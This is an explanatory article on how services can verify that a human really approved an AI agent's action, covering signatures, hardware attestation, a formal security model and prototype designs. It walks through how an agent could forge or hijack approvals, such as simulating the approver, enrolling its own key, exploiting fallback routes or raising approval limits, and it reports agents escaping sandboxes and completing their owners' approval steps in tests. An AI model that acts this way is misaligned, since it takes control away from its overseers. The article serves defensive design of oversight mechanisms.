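# Enforcing human approval of AI actions: signatures, liveness checks, proof of personhood and their limits

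## What a machine must check before it can say that a human approved

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to take actions such as sending email, moving money, editing files or running commands. Agents make mistakes, and they can follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or a message, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Many developers therefore require a person to approve an agent's action before it runs. Engineers call this arrangement a "human in the loop", and the check that enforces it is an approval gate. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time.

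Firms ask for human approval because an agent with access to a mailbox and a payment account can do expensive damage. Payment rules require it so that nobody can use a customer's consent to one transfer to make another. Governments ask for it so that a person can step in when a high-risk AI system threatens someone's safety or rights. The EU does this through the AI Act's provisions on human oversight.

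The gate is software that receives only data from a network, and it is hard to tell from that data whether a live human really approved.

Dana is a finance officer. Her agent has read an invoice in her inbox and prepared a payment of 4,800 euros to a new supplier, which her firm requires her to approve before the money leaves. The agent runs on her work computer, which together with its software is called the platform. A server elsewhere, called the service, holds the gate, verifies the approval and carries out the transfer. A few seconds after the agent files its request, the service receives a message that Dana has approved the payment, and it must now either pay or refuse.

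*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of such gates, says that the service must determine, for any message it receives, whether the human was responsible for it. Informally, this means that she saw the message and approved it. In the paper's basic model, everything Dana sends to the service passes through the platform, which the agent controls completely. The paper defends this harsh assumption on the grounds that agents have already escaped the sandboxes meant to confine them, and that language models can find and exploit unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. The problem under this assumption is that Dana's click and the agent's imitation of it reach the service through the same platform.

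A machine cannot use a line in the agent's own log ("Dana approved, 14:02") to verify that a human approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents often record their own approvals, and that by default nothing else keeps an independent record of what they did. People who build approval gates use cryptography instead.

### Hashes, keys, challenges and attestations

A hash function turns any file or message into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a standard hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is a payment order or a whole library. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing an amount from 4,800 to 4,900 gives a digest that looks unrelated. Nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so the digest can represent Dana's payment order, including its amount, payee and account number.

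A digital signature needs a pair of keys, which are large numbers. Dana's device keeps the private key secret, and the service holds the matching public key. The device combines the private key with the digest to make a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the digest.

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how little goes into the check. Take a toy public key made of the numbers 33 and 3, a private key of 7, and suppose the digest of the payment order is 2. The device raises 2 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

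$$2^7 \bmod 33 = 29.$$

That 29 is the signature. The service hashes the payment order for itself, then raises the signature to the power 3:

$$29^3 \bmod 33 = 2.$$

The result matches the digest, so the service accepts. With numbers this small anyone could work out the 7. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method recovers the private key from one of those in a feasible time. (Real schemes also pad the digest before signing it, and many newer ones use different mathematics.)

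A signature made yesterday still verifies today. To make sure a signature is new, the service sends a challenge, an unpredictable value that it uses only once, and accepts only a signature that covers it. This is called challenge and response. Passkeys, the password replacements on most recent phones, work this way. An authenticator on the device holds the private key. Under WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, the authenticator signs data that depends on the challenge and on the web address of the site requesting the signature. In their design for approvals, Kodathala and colleagues compute the challenge from the digest of the action, so an ordinary passkey signature also covers the payment.

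None of this shows the service where the private key is stored. An agent could generate a key pair on Dana's computer, register the public key under her name and then sign whatever it liked. The usual remedy is an attestation, a signed statement about where a key is held and what software is using it, which the service can check against the device manufacturer's key. YubiKeys (small hardware security keys) and Ledger's hardware wallets can attest to the keys they generate, and phones generally offer something similar. Without an attestation, as Breckenridge and colleagues note, the service cannot rule out that the key it has on file belongs to an adversary.

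An attestation only covers equipment, though. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) therefore gives separate verdicts on whether the platform is what its operator claims and whether the action had valid authorisation. An action can look properly authorised in the log while the hardware evidence contradicts the operator's account of the machine. A genuine, untampered phone can also sign a payment that its owner had no right to approve.

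### What a valid signature establishes

The earlier arithmetic contains 29, 3, 33 and 2, but nothing that identifies Dana. The check establishes a relation between a key and a string of data. Anything about a person has to come from the key's history: who registered it, what kind of device stores it, and who or what can use it.

Just after American lawmakers wrote digital signatures into federal law, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000) published "Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures" in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He imagines a judge with two documents. Alice signed one on paper in ink, so the judge knows that she held it and has some reason to believe she read it and agreed. The other has a digital signature, and the judge cannot tell from it whether Alice ever saw the document.

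Schneier had signed thousands of electronic documents, but his computer had done the calculation every time. He had to trust that the program would sign the message he meant and would not secretly send a copy of his private key to somebody else. A malicious version could display one message and sign another. Moving the key into a secure chip would not help, he argued, because the chip would still depend on the untrusted computer for its input and output. The signature proves that the private key was in some computer when that computer made the signature. It takes a small assumption to conclude that Alice, the key's owner, entered it, and in his view a much larger one to conclude that she intended to sign that particular document.

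Two days later, Peter Wayner (2000) replied on a cryptography mailing list that Schneier had listed some real problems but "throws the baby out with the bathwater". Wayner has a point, since a handwritten signature doesn't prove intent by itself either. Schneier concedes in passing that a court generally wants Alice's testimony or a handwriting expert as well. He also allows that digital signatures work well enough when the sums are small or when it is enough to know which computer signed. But Wayner's complaint doesn't weaken Schneier's analysis of what the mathematics proves, which is the part that matters for an approval gate.

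If anything, the problem has got worse since 2000, when the worry was a computer infected by a virus. Dana's agent needs no virus, because she gave it access to her mailbox and browser herself. Schneier's remedy was a small separate computer with its own screen and keyboard, on which Alice could read a document and sign it. The prototype that Breckenridge and colleagues built in 2026 uses a phone or a hardware wallet in much the same role.

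Kodathala and colleagues distinguish the claims on either side of Schneier's gap. The key-level claim is that Dana's authenticator signed this digest for this approval, and anyone can check it using only her public key. The consent-level claim is that Dana saw the action. It holds only if the software displayed the request accurately on her screen, which can't be verified with the public key.

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, makes the same distinction in its standard for digital credentials, such as a driving licence or staff card in signed electronic form. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as the evaluation of whether a credential is an authentic and current statement of its issuer. The verifier checks the format, the signature or other securing mechanism and, if the credential has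 one, its status. The standard also states, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." The verifier decides whether to rely on the claims in a second step, validation, by applying its own rules about which issuers it trusts for what. The standard requires this step but lets the verifier choose how to do it.

Suppose Dana's firm has issued her a credential stating that she may approve payments of up to 10,000 euros. The service can verify almost instantly that the firm issued the credential and has not revoked it, but this check does not establish that the firm's records were right or that somebody remembered to revoke the credential when Dana changed jobs. The person presenting a credential may also be someone other than the person it describes, as in the standard's example of a parent who holds a child's credential.

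Proofs of human approval differ in whose statement a service verifies. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes passkey-like credentials for agents, with a flag in the agent's signed messages that means a human approved the specific action. Because the agent's signature alone would show only that the agent's key had signed a message containing the flag, the design requires the approver's own passkey signature, over the hash of the same data, to accompany it. An experimental protocol from the face-verification company iProov instead binds "a provider's assertion" of human presence and approval to a machine-readable action, according to McConvey (2026) in *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*. A service that checks such a proof can confirm that the provider made the assertion, but the assertion's reliability depends on how well the provider's test detects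 whether a person is in front of the camera.

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, examines a record of human approval that carries a hash and an external timestamp. An auditor can confirm from this record that it is unchanged and existed by a certain time, but not that the approval was legally valid or that the approver understood the consequences. Even showing that a particular person made a particular decision requires separate checks on the approver's identity, role and scope of authority, the period for which that authority ran, any delegation, and which version of the policy applied. According to *Anumati* (2026), a paper on consent in agent protocols, a timestamped "I accept" proves that a party agreed but not that the party understood.

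### Six questions about one payment

After verifying a signature, a machine must make several inferences before it can conclude that Dana approved the payment. Any one of them can be wrong even when the others are right. They can be reduced to six questions.

1. Could the agent have produced the approval itself? If the service emails Dana a six-digit code and the agent reads her mail, the right code shows only that someone or something opened the message.
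2. Does the approval cover exactly this action, now and once? Dana may have agreed to 4,800 euros for the supplier while the order that runs pays 48,000, or pays a different account, or pays the correct sum twice.
3. Was the person shown that action? Her phone can sign the digest of one payment while its screen describes another.
4. Did a living person act? Software can use some keys without anybody touching the device, and a face check can receive a recording in place of a face.
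5. Was it the right person, or a distinct one? A colleague holding Dana's unlocked phone is certainly alive. The firm needs Dana in particular, though a rule that two people must approve large payments also needs the second person not to be Dana again.
6. Did that person judge the request? Dana might tap "approve" on the fortieth request of the afternoon without reading it.

Approval steps in current use tend to do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Kodathala and colleagues examine several. A "reply yes to continue" in the agent's own chat fails on the first question, since anyone who can write in that channel can answer. Sending the request to Dana's phone prevents the agent from tapping "approve" itself, but if the agent still writes the text, she is approving its description of the payment. A one-time code from a separate device carries no information about what it approves,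 so an attacker can attach it to any payment. Kodathala and colleagues consider an approval protective only if compromising the agent is not enough to produce it and it commits to exactly the action that executes. These conditions correspond to the first two questions, and their further requirement that trusted software display the request comes close to covering the third. They acknowledge that a person can pass every such test and still approve something harmful that the screen displayed truthfully.

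Breckenridge and colleagues define a sound gate mathematically by two properties. Completeness means that the gate accepts an honest person's approval, and approval-binding means that no adversary can get the service to accept an approval the person did not grant. To make "did not grant" precise, they model the human as a very simple program that receives a request and a single bit from outside, and approves if the bit is 1. The definition leaves the later questions to whatever sets that bit. A proof of approval-binding then guarantees that whenever the service accepts a payment, the human received a request for that payment and the bit was 1.

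The model does not cover how the bit came to be 1. The theorem holds whether Dana rang the supplier to confirm the account number or was just trying to clear her screen before lunch. Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly set aside rubber-stamping and the question of whether people correctly understand the requests they see. They also assume that the device belongs to the right person, and remark that if Dana handed it to somebody else, only a biometric check on every approval would prevent that person from approving in her place.

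## Keeping the gate, the key and the approval device out of the agent's reach

The simplest approval step runs in the same program as the agent. The program prints "Pay 4,800 euros? y/n" and continues when it receives a y. *Agent Authenticator* reviews five incidents in which attackers stole or misused credentials, and lists this kind of arrangement among four recurring faults. Whatever subverts the agent can also reach a safeguard inside the agent's process. Moving the gate to a server helps, but Dana's answer still travels through the platform. In tests by Breckenridge and colleagues, agents built on several current models completed approval steps meant for their owners.

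*I-HITL* stands for "inalienable human in the loop", meaning that nobody can take the approval away from the person. The paper proves which arrangements can guarantee this against any agent, however capable. Its method comes from *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, in which Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015) worked out when a person can communicate securely with a server through a compromised computer. They had online banking and internet voting in mind.

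### Parties, channels and two guarantees

The model has a human (H), a platform (P) and a service (S), and the agent controls the platform. It can also include a fourth party, which Breckenridge and colleagues call the trusted entity (T). T must behave honestly and be outside the agent's control. It is usually a confirmation device, such as a phone or a hardware wallet, but a bank branch that Dana visits in person would also qualify.

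Messages travel on channels. Each channel runs in one direction, and its label fixes what an adversary on the line can do:

- **ins** (insecure): the adversary reads every message, and can alter messages or inject its own.
- **auth** (authentic): the adversary reads every message but can neither alter nor inject any.
- **conf** (confidential): the adversary learns nothing about the messages but can inject its own.
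- **sec** (secure): the channel is both authentic and confidential.

A postcard in unforgeable handwriting would be an authentic channel. A locked letterbox would be a confidential channel, because anybody can drop letters in but only the owner can read them. The adversary can also delay or drop messages on every channel, so no protocol in this model can guarantee that Dana's approval arrives.

A protocol has three parts. *Enroll* ends with the service storing a verification string $vk$, in practice a public key. *Approve(m)* runs for a message $m$, such as a payment order, and ends with the service holding a proof $\pi$, in practice a signature. *Verify* takes $vk$, $m$ and $\pi$ and returns 1 or 0.

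Completeness means that *Verify* returns 1 whenever everyone follows the protocol, the adversary only listens, and the human approves. Without this requirement, a gate that refused everything would count as perfectly secure.

Approval-binding gives the adversary a great deal of freedom. It chooses the program that the platform runs and uses every channel as far as the label permits. It can start any number of approval sessions on messages of its choice, and it even decides which requests the human approves. The protocol is approval-binding if, despite all this, every pair $(m^*, \pi^*)$ that the adversary can produce satisfies

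$$\mathsf{Verify}(vk, m^*, \pi^*) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; H.\mathsf{Approved}(m^*) = 1,$$

where the right-hand side means that the human received a request for $m^*$ and approved it. Letting the adversary pick the human's decisions sounds odd, but it covers an agent that talks Dana into approving a hundred harmless payments. None of those approvals may help it to push through the one she refused. The adversary is active during enrolment too, so the definition also covers an agent that tries to register a key of its own.

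The proofs assume perfect cryptography, meaning that nobody can forge a signature or guess a fresh random value. Breckenridge and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work.

### Why the agent's computer alone is never enough

In what Breckenridge and colleagues call the plain topology, there is no T, and everything between Dana and the service passes through the platform. They prove that no complete protocol in this topology is approval-binding (Theorem 4).

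Suppose we have a complete protocol. Dana's part in it, however elaborate, is a procedure that determines what she sends back for each message she receives and each decision she makes. The agent attacks the protocol as follows.

1. It runs a copy of Dana's procedure on her computer. During enrolment, it passes everything meant for Dana to the copy, and treats the copy's replies as hers.
2. It starts an approval for a payment of 48,000 euros to an account of its choice, and sets the copy's decision to "approve".
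3. The service communicates only with the platform, so it receives exactly the messages it would have received if Dana had been there and agreed.
4. The protocol is complete, so the service accepts those messages in the honest case. It therefore accepts them here.
5. The real Dana has received no request, so $H.\mathsf{Approved}(m) = 0$ and the protocol is not approval-binding.

Completeness causes the problem, because any gate that opens for the real Dana also opens for the copy. The theorem would hold even if Dana could do public-key cryptography in her head, since the copy could do the same and the service could not tell whose public key it had received. The argument assumes that software can imitate Dana's part. A puzzle that only people could solve would break that assumption, but Breckenridge and colleagues expect current agents to be able to solve CAPTCHAs.

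Dana cannot rely on an ordinary password to approve payments, because typing it once on the agent's computer exposes it. The model assumes that nobody starts with any knowledge, but Basin and colleagues also consider a human and a server that share secrets from the start. If they share two random values $x$ and $y$ that the platform does not have, Dana can send $x$ to mean $y$ over any path to the server. But $x$ works only once, because the platform has then seen it. A person who needed a new secret for every payment would read them from a printed sheet, which Basin and colleagues count as a device.

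Many proposals for authorising agents build on existing login systems and don't specify how the person's approval reaches the service. If Dana reaches the login page or the approval prompt through the agent's platform, the theorem applies to those designs too.

### What the confirmation device must provide

With T added, there are four more channels to consider. Write $\ell_{TH}$ for the label on the channel from the device to the human, $\ell_{HT}$ for the one in the other direction, and $\ell_{TS}$ and $\ell_{ST}$ for those between the device and the service. Theorem 7 of Breckenridge and colleagues is that a complete, approval-binding protocol exists if and only if

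$$\ell_{TH} \in \{\mathsf{conf}, \mathsf{sec}\} \ \text{ or } \ \ell_{HT} \in \{\mathsf{auth}, \mathsf{sec}\}$$

and

$$\ell_{ST} \in \{\mathsf{conf}, \mathsf{sec}\} \ \text{ or } \ \ell_{TS} \in \{\mathsf{auth}, \mathsf{sec}\}.$$

Either the device can show Dana something the agent cannot read, or Dana can send the device something the agent cannot forge. Similarly, either the service can send the device something the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something the agent cannot forge.

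The copying trick shows why both sides are necessary. If the human side fails, the agent can read whatever the device shows Dana and forge her replies, so a copy of Dana can take her place. If the service side fails, the agent runs a copy of the device as well, and the service enrols the copy's key instead of the real device's.

To show that the conditions are sufficient, Breckenridge and colleagues construct protocols that work. One of them suits a device with an authentic channel to the service and an authentic channel from the human. To enrol, the device generates a key pair and sends the public key $vk$ to the service, which stores it. An approval then goes like this:

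1. The service sends the payment order $m$ to the platform, which passes it to Dana as a request.
2. If she agrees, Dana sends $m$ to the device.
3. The device signs $m$ and hands the signature to the platform, which forwards it.
4. The service checks the signature against $m$ and $vk$.

The agent carries most of these messages and can lose or change any of them. If it changes the order to 48,000 euros, Dana receives a request for 48,000 euros and decides on that amount. The service stores only the device's key, and the device signs only what Dana sends it, so a valid signature on $m$ implies that she approved $m$.

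In one variant, a device with no buttons can be enough if the agent cannot read its screen. The device shows the payment with a fresh random code beside it, and Dana types both into her compromised computer. The device signs only if it receives that code with that payment. The agent sees the code once Dana types it, but by then she has approved the payment it belongs to.

Basin and colleagues reached a similar result eleven years earlier. In their model, a human with no prior secrets can send messages securely to a server in exactly two situations. Either her device can show her something and there is some path from her to the server, or she can enter something into the device and there is some path from it to the server. In one of their examples, the user types a message into a computer, which forwards it to a small device with a display. The device shows the message and a short code computed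 from the message and a key it shares with the server, and the user types the code back into the computer. They used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to confirm that the server could rely on the message coming from the user.

Basin and colleagues assume that the device's own channels are secure and that it already shares a key with the server. Breckenridge and colleagues assume neither, so they have to explain how a service can come to trust a device's key.

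### Attested keys, and keys that nobody can export

Everything between the device and the service starts out insecure. The service can only build a more secure channel with a key that the device holds and the adversary does not. An attestation from the manufacturer shows that the device holds the key, but whether anyone else has a copy depends on whether the owner can extract it.

An Android app can ask the phone to generate a key in a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the main processor, or in a separate security chip called StrongBox. The phone then attests to the key by issuing a certificate for it. According to Android's *Key and ID attestation*, the certificate records how securely the phone stores the key, the challenge that the service sent, how the user must authenticate before using the key, which app the key belongs to, and the phone's boot state when it generated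 the key. A chain of signatures links the certificate to a Google root key.

Android's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* describes the attested key as locked in this hardware, so that nobody can export or clone it. Android's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* makes the weaker claim that a valid certificate chain means the key is in "hardware that Google believes to be secure". The same guide lists several ways the check can go wrong. A compromised phone may falsify the result if the check runs on the phone itself, so the check belongs on a separate server. Some old phones produce certificates in the same format but sign them with a key that anybody can copy from Android's public source code. An attacker can also extend a genuine chain with false certificates, so the service should trust only the key description nearest the root.

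Genuine attestation keys leak, too. Google typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, but a service that doesn't check the revocation list keeps accepting forgeries signed with that key. Newer phones receive their attestation keys over the network instead of at the factory, which according to Android prevents this kind of leak.

*Agent Authenticator* would reduce each manufacturer's format to four levels so that services don't have to handle the details. Level 0 covers keys in ordinary software, and level 2 covers keys in dedicated hardware. At level 3 the hardware also isolates the agent's code. A service could then require "level 2 and human approval" for publishing software. The design, which nobody has fully built yet, keeps the agent's keys in a separate program on the same machine and explicitly excludes attackers with administrator rights on that machine.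 *I-HITL* does not exclude attackers with that level of access to the platform.

### The person who wants the agent to approve

So far Dana has been honest, but she may get tired of approving payments and let the agent do it for her. Breckenridge and colleagues call such a person adversarial, although she may just be lazy rather than malicious. She could also plan to blame the agent if something goes wrong.

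Many cryptocurrency wallets can display a recovery phrase, a list of words from which the owner can recreate the key if the wallet breaks. Dana can keep the phrase private, but if she pastes it into the agent's chat, the service can no longer distinguish the agent's approvals from hers. An attested key that its owner can extract is therefore good enough if she is honest, but not if she wants to delegate her approvals to the agent. An attested key that she can't extract works in both cases. Without attestation, the key is no use in either case.

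An arrangement provides weak I-HITL if it meets the conditions of Theorem 7 only when the human is honest, and strong I-HITL if it meets them even when she tries to delegate. The strong version matters to a service that needs to hold somebody accountable, because Dana can no longer claim that the agent approved the payment without her knowledge.

The rule for a non-exportable key is stricter than the name suggests. Breckenridge and colleagues require that the human have no means of letting the agent impersonate the device, which also rules out registering a second device under the agent's control. Their model assumes that agents cannot physically touch a device, but they concede that a determined person could attach a machine that presses the buttons. They consider having to do this a significant barrier. That seems truer of a fingerprint sensor than of a button, though a person who built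 a button-pressing machine would find it hard to deny knowing about it.

### Screens and buttons

The human-side labels depend on the device's display and input. If the agent cannot show Dana a false request that appears to come from the device, the display is trusted and the channel from device to human is authentic. If the agent cannot read the display, the display is private and the channel is confidential. A display that is both trusted and private makes the channel secure.

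An input is trusted if software cannot operate it. On-screen buttons on a phone usually aren't trusted, because phone agents operate other apps through accessibility tools that can read and tap the screen. The buttons on a hardware wallet are trusted, and so is a phone's fingerprint sensor, which sends its reading directly to secure hardware.

If Dana can type the whole payment on a trusted keypad, the channel from her to the device is authentic even if the display is untrusted. A single button transmits only "yes", so its meaning depends on what she saw. If the display is trusted, pressing the button amounts to sending the displayed payment, and the channel is authentic. Otherwise, the agent can show her 4,800 euros while the device signs 48,000, and the channel is insecure even though she pressed the button herself.

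Breckenridge and colleagues also credit a device only for properties that the service can confirm, so a good screen counts as a bad one if it leaves no evidence of its quality. This rule explains some of their harsher verdicts.

| Confirmation device | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text message | Fails | An agent with access to the messages can read the code, and there is no key to attest |
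| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Fails | The agent can copy the secret from the QR code at enrolment, and the app never shows the payment |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Fails | The service has no evidence of where the key is |
| Security key without a screen, such as a YubiKey | Fails | The key is attested and the touch is real, but the platform chooses what the person sees |
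| Bank card reader with keypad and screen | Weak | It protects an honest person, but she can give the agent her card and PIN |
| Wultra Talisman, a USB token with a screen and keypad | Strong | It shows the action on its own screen and signs after the person enters a PIN |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax with the Countersign app | Strong | The agent cannot reach the screen, the buttons or the key |
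| Countersign on an Android phone | Strong | Attestation covers the key, the app and the fingerprint requirement |
| Countersign on an iPhone | Strong if the operating system is intact | The service cannot check for tampering with iOS |

The World app, which carries a proof-of-personhood credential, also fails, because its default confirmation is a tap on the screen.

The verdict on security keys contradicts their marketing. Kaul, who works on identity systems at IBM, describes a joint design from March 2026 in a post on the website of Yubico, which makes YubiKeys. When an agent attempts a risky action, the system sends a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" by a separate route to the responsible person, who taps a YubiKey to approve it. Kaul claims that nobody can replay or remotely manipulate the authorisation, and that it proves which verified human gave it.

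The touch is real evidence, and the key is well protected. But a YubiKey has the weakness Schneier saw in secure chips, since it depends on another machine for what it signs. If the approver reads the request on the agent's platform, the agent can show her a different vendor from the one in the request she signs. She is much safer reading it on a phone the agent can't reach, but the service can't tell from the YubiKey's signature where she read the request. According to Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys*, newer YubiKeys can sign individual actions as well as logins. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* specifies one touch per signature, but the key still has no screen to show the approver what she is signing.

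The bank card reader comes close to the strong standard. Dana inserts her card, enters her PIN and the payment details on the reader, and types the resulting code into her computer. There is no attestation, but the bank wrote the key onto the card and delivered the card outside the platform, so the bank at least can be sure where the key is, and nobody can export it. But the reader holds no secret of its own, so Dana can leave her card in a reader connected to her computer and tell the agent the PIN.

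Push-approval apps fail because the service has to trust the app's provider, though this may not matter to every firm. Duo, for example, lets a service send any action to a person's phone and reports back "allow" or "deny". A service could get strong I-HITL on Android if it trusted Duo to check the phone, display the text faithfully and report honestly. But the service can't verify any of this itself, and it gets no proof that it could show to an auditor or a court.

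### Countersign and what it takes on trust

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype, Countersign, to show that existing phones can meet the conditions. They assessed it themselves, though they have published the code. They tested it on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex wallet. The core logic takes about a thousand lines of code on the server and 150 in each app, so most of the security comes from existing functions of the phones and wallet.

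On Android, the app generates a signing key in secure hardware and sets it to require a fingerprint or similar biometric for every use. It sends the service the public key with its attestation, along with a verdict from Google Play Integrity on whether the phone runs an unmodified system and the app is the one from Google's store. The attestation and the verdict must both match the service's challenge. When a payment needs approval, the app displays it in a window that other apps are blocked from drawing over. After Dana presents her fingerprint, the app signs the exact text on the screen.

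The phone's hardware enforces the fingerprint check but gets no information about what was on the screen, so the link between the two depends on the app and the operating system. Breckenridge and colleagues treat Dana's computer as fully compromised because of unknown operating-system flaws, but such flaws can exist on a phone as well. Countersign withstands an agent on the phone that uses accessibility tools to read the screen, but not one that takes over the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every approval comes with a fresh verdict, but the underlying check measures the system only when the phone starts, so it can miss a later takeover. Android's *Protected Confirmation*, a prompt displayed by secure hardware, was meant to remove the dependence on the app and operating system, but Breckenridge and colleagues report that it was deprecated because of low adoption and high maintenance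 costs.

The iPhone version needs more trust. Apple's attestation covers the app and the key but not the integrity of iOS, so the service has to assume that nobody has jailbroken the phone (removed Apple's restrictions on it). The keys that Apple attests also cannot require a face or fingerprint. Countersign uses a second key that can, but the service has to trust the app to enforce that requirement. Apple issues the attestation once, at enrolment, and the service cannot refresh it. These limits weaken a guarantee against humans who delegate their approvals, because the phone's owner is the person best placed to jailbreak it.

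A Ledger wallet avoids most of these assumptions. Its secure chip runs the app, holds a key that never leaves it, and ties every signature to the app that requested it. The agent cannot run code on the wallet, so the screen is private as well as trusted. The service must still trust Ledger's root key, as it must trust Google's or Apple's for a phone, but it needs Ledger only when the device is set up. The drawbacks are the cost of the hardware and the need for the Countersign app, since none of Ledger's existing apps can handle these approvals.

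### Enrolment, lost devices and fallback routes

An attestation proves that a key is in a genuine phone, but anybody can buy a genuine phone. The theorem has only one human and one device, so it takes for granted that the device is Dana's. To establish this, Breckenridge and colleagues suggest enrolling the device from a session that the person authenticated before the agent controlled the platform, or having the device collect biometrics for the service to check. For Dana's firm, the simplest method would be to register her phone in person before anybody installs the agent.

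Existing products often enrol people through the computer that the approval is meant to guard against. With Duo, an activation code on that computer authorises the new phone, so an agent that reads the code can enrol its own key. *Agent Authenticator* requires the human's existing passkey to sign each new agent credential. This stops the agent from registering itself, provided the passkey was enrolled safely.

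If Dana loses her phone, she has to enrol again from scratch. Countersign deliberately offers no way to recover the key, because if she could restore a backup on a new phone, she could also give it to the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues mention that the service could keep an encrypted copy of the key, but releasing it would require a procedure much like enrolment.

Replacing a phone therefore has to be as hard as enrolling the first one. Suppose the firm's help desk registers a new phone for anyone who clicks a link in Dana's mailbox. The agent can then report her phone lost, and whoever controls the agent can enrol their own phone, for which the service will receive a valid attestation. To avoid locking Dana out, the firm can enrol a second device for her in advance, under the same checks as the first. When a device is lost, the firm also has to revoke its key. *Agent Authenticator* provides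 for revocation by an administrator, as well as when attestation fails or a credential's signature counter stops increasing, which suggests that somebody has cloned the key.

The same reasoning applies to every alternative way of approving. If a service has $n$ routes and pays when any one of them accepts,

$$\mathsf{Accept}(m) = A_1(m) \lor A_2(m) \lor \dots \lor A_n(m),$$

then the gate is approval-binding only if each route is. A firm that issues hardware wallets and also accepts a texted code "in case of problems" has a gate as strong as the texted code. Breckenridge and colleagues find such fallbacks in push-approval apps, including text messages, exportable passcode seeds and re-enrolment from a backup. These make sense for logging in, where the service trusts the person and a lockout is the likelier problem. They defeat the purpose of an approval gate. The settings page counts as a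 route too, because an agent that can raise the limit below which payments need no approval has no use for a forged one.

All of this requires a service that the agent cannot alter. A bank's server easily meets that condition, but no server controls access to the files on Dana's own computer. Breckenridge and colleagues say that protecting those files would require a local service isolated from the agent, for example inside a hardware enclave, and a confirmation device that is also beyond the agent's reach. They leave open how to do this for company systems and for the infrastructure on which AI developers run their most advanced models, where an agent might operate the gate that is supposed to control it.

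## Tying the approval to one exact action

In the protocols that Breckenridge and colleagues proved secure, Dana's device signs the whole message, not just a "yes". Doing this with real payment orders takes some care because several programs handle an order on its way to the bank, each may write it slightly differently, and a signature covers only one exact string of bits.

### From request to payment

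Kodathala and colleagues built an approval system called Agent Step-Up (ASU) to test this kind of signature. Its service first rewrites each request in a canonical form, a format that allows only one way of writing any given action. Slightly simplified, Dana's payment might look like this:

```
{"account":"DE89370400440532013000","amount":480000,"currency":"EUR","tool":"pay"}
```

The field names are in alphabetical order, there are no spaces, and the amount is in cents. The payment then goes through these steps:

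1. The service stores this text and computes its SHA-256 digest, $h$.
2. The service computes a challenge, $c = \mathrm{SHA256}(tag, h, id, n, g)$.
3. Dana's phone opens a page from the service that shows the stored payment. The agent receives only $id$, the approval's identifier.
4. Dana approves, and the authenticator on her phone signs data that includes $c$.
5. The service checks the signature against Dana's public key and marks the approval as granted.
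6. The agent comes back with $id$. The service marks the approval as used and makes the stored payment.

In the challenge, $tag$ is a fixed label for this type of approval, $n$ is a random value the service uses only once, and $g$ is the digest of any standing permission Dana grants at the same time.

Suppose the agent comes back in step 6 and asks for 48,000 euros. The amount in the canonical form becomes 4800000, which gives a different $h$ and a different $c$, so Dana's signature no longer matches. Changing one digit of the account number has the same effect. ASU compares the digests, returns an error and pays nothing.

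A service could instead check that the agent's second request has the right digest and then run that request. This is safe only if the program that computes the digest and the program that makes the payment interpret the request the same way. If a request contains the field "amount" twice, one program may keep the first value and the other the last. Running the stored copy avoids this problem because the agent's second version never reaches the bank. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software, does this by saving the complete call as a snapshot, suspending the agent's task, and resuming from the snapshot after approval.

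### Why each action needs exactly one encoding

For any two actions $a$ and $b$, a canonical form should satisfy

$$\mathrm{Canon}(a) = \mathrm{Canon}(b) \iff a \text{ and } b \text{ are the same action.}$$

If one action has two encodings, it also has two digests, and a genuine approval may fail. Kodathala and colleagues found an example in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which otherwise ties approvals to actions very well. The toolkit writes decimal numbers the way Python does, so for three of five sample numbers, a checker written in another language would compute a different digest. The payment would then be refused, which is inconvenient but safe. The problem would be worse for a service that uses digests to spot duplicate invoices, because it would treat the two encodings as two payments.

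Two different actions sharing an encoding is more dangerous. If a service joins the account number to the amount, a payment of 4,800 to account 7001 becomes 70014800, and so does a payment of 800 to account 70014. A signature on one is also valid for the other, and hashing doesn't prevent this because the input is the same. ASU avoids the problem by labelling every field in both the action and the challenge.

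Leaving out a field causes a similar problem. Without the currency, 4,800 euros and 4,800 pounds have the same digest. In *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the payments company ChainIT, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) include fields for the payer, the source and destination of the money, the amount, the currency, the payment network, the fees and the period of validity.

ASU uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a published standard that fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers. JCS has no rules specific to payments or files, so ASU applies further rules first. It converts email addresses to lower case, expands file paths to their full form, and splits commands into separate arguments. It rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list. A call can contain only one amount, and ASU never adds amounts together, so an agent can't hide a large payment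 behind a second, negative figure.

### Dynamic linking and signed mandates

European payment law already requires this for remote payments, under the name dynamic linking. As Kodathala and colleagues summarise Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the customer's authentication code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both while authenticating, and a change to either must invalidate the code.

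Two fields cover most of what can go wrong with a bank transfer, but an agent that also sends email may do harm through a hidden recipient, an attachment or one sentence of the text. Kodathala and colleagues therefore extend the link to every argument.

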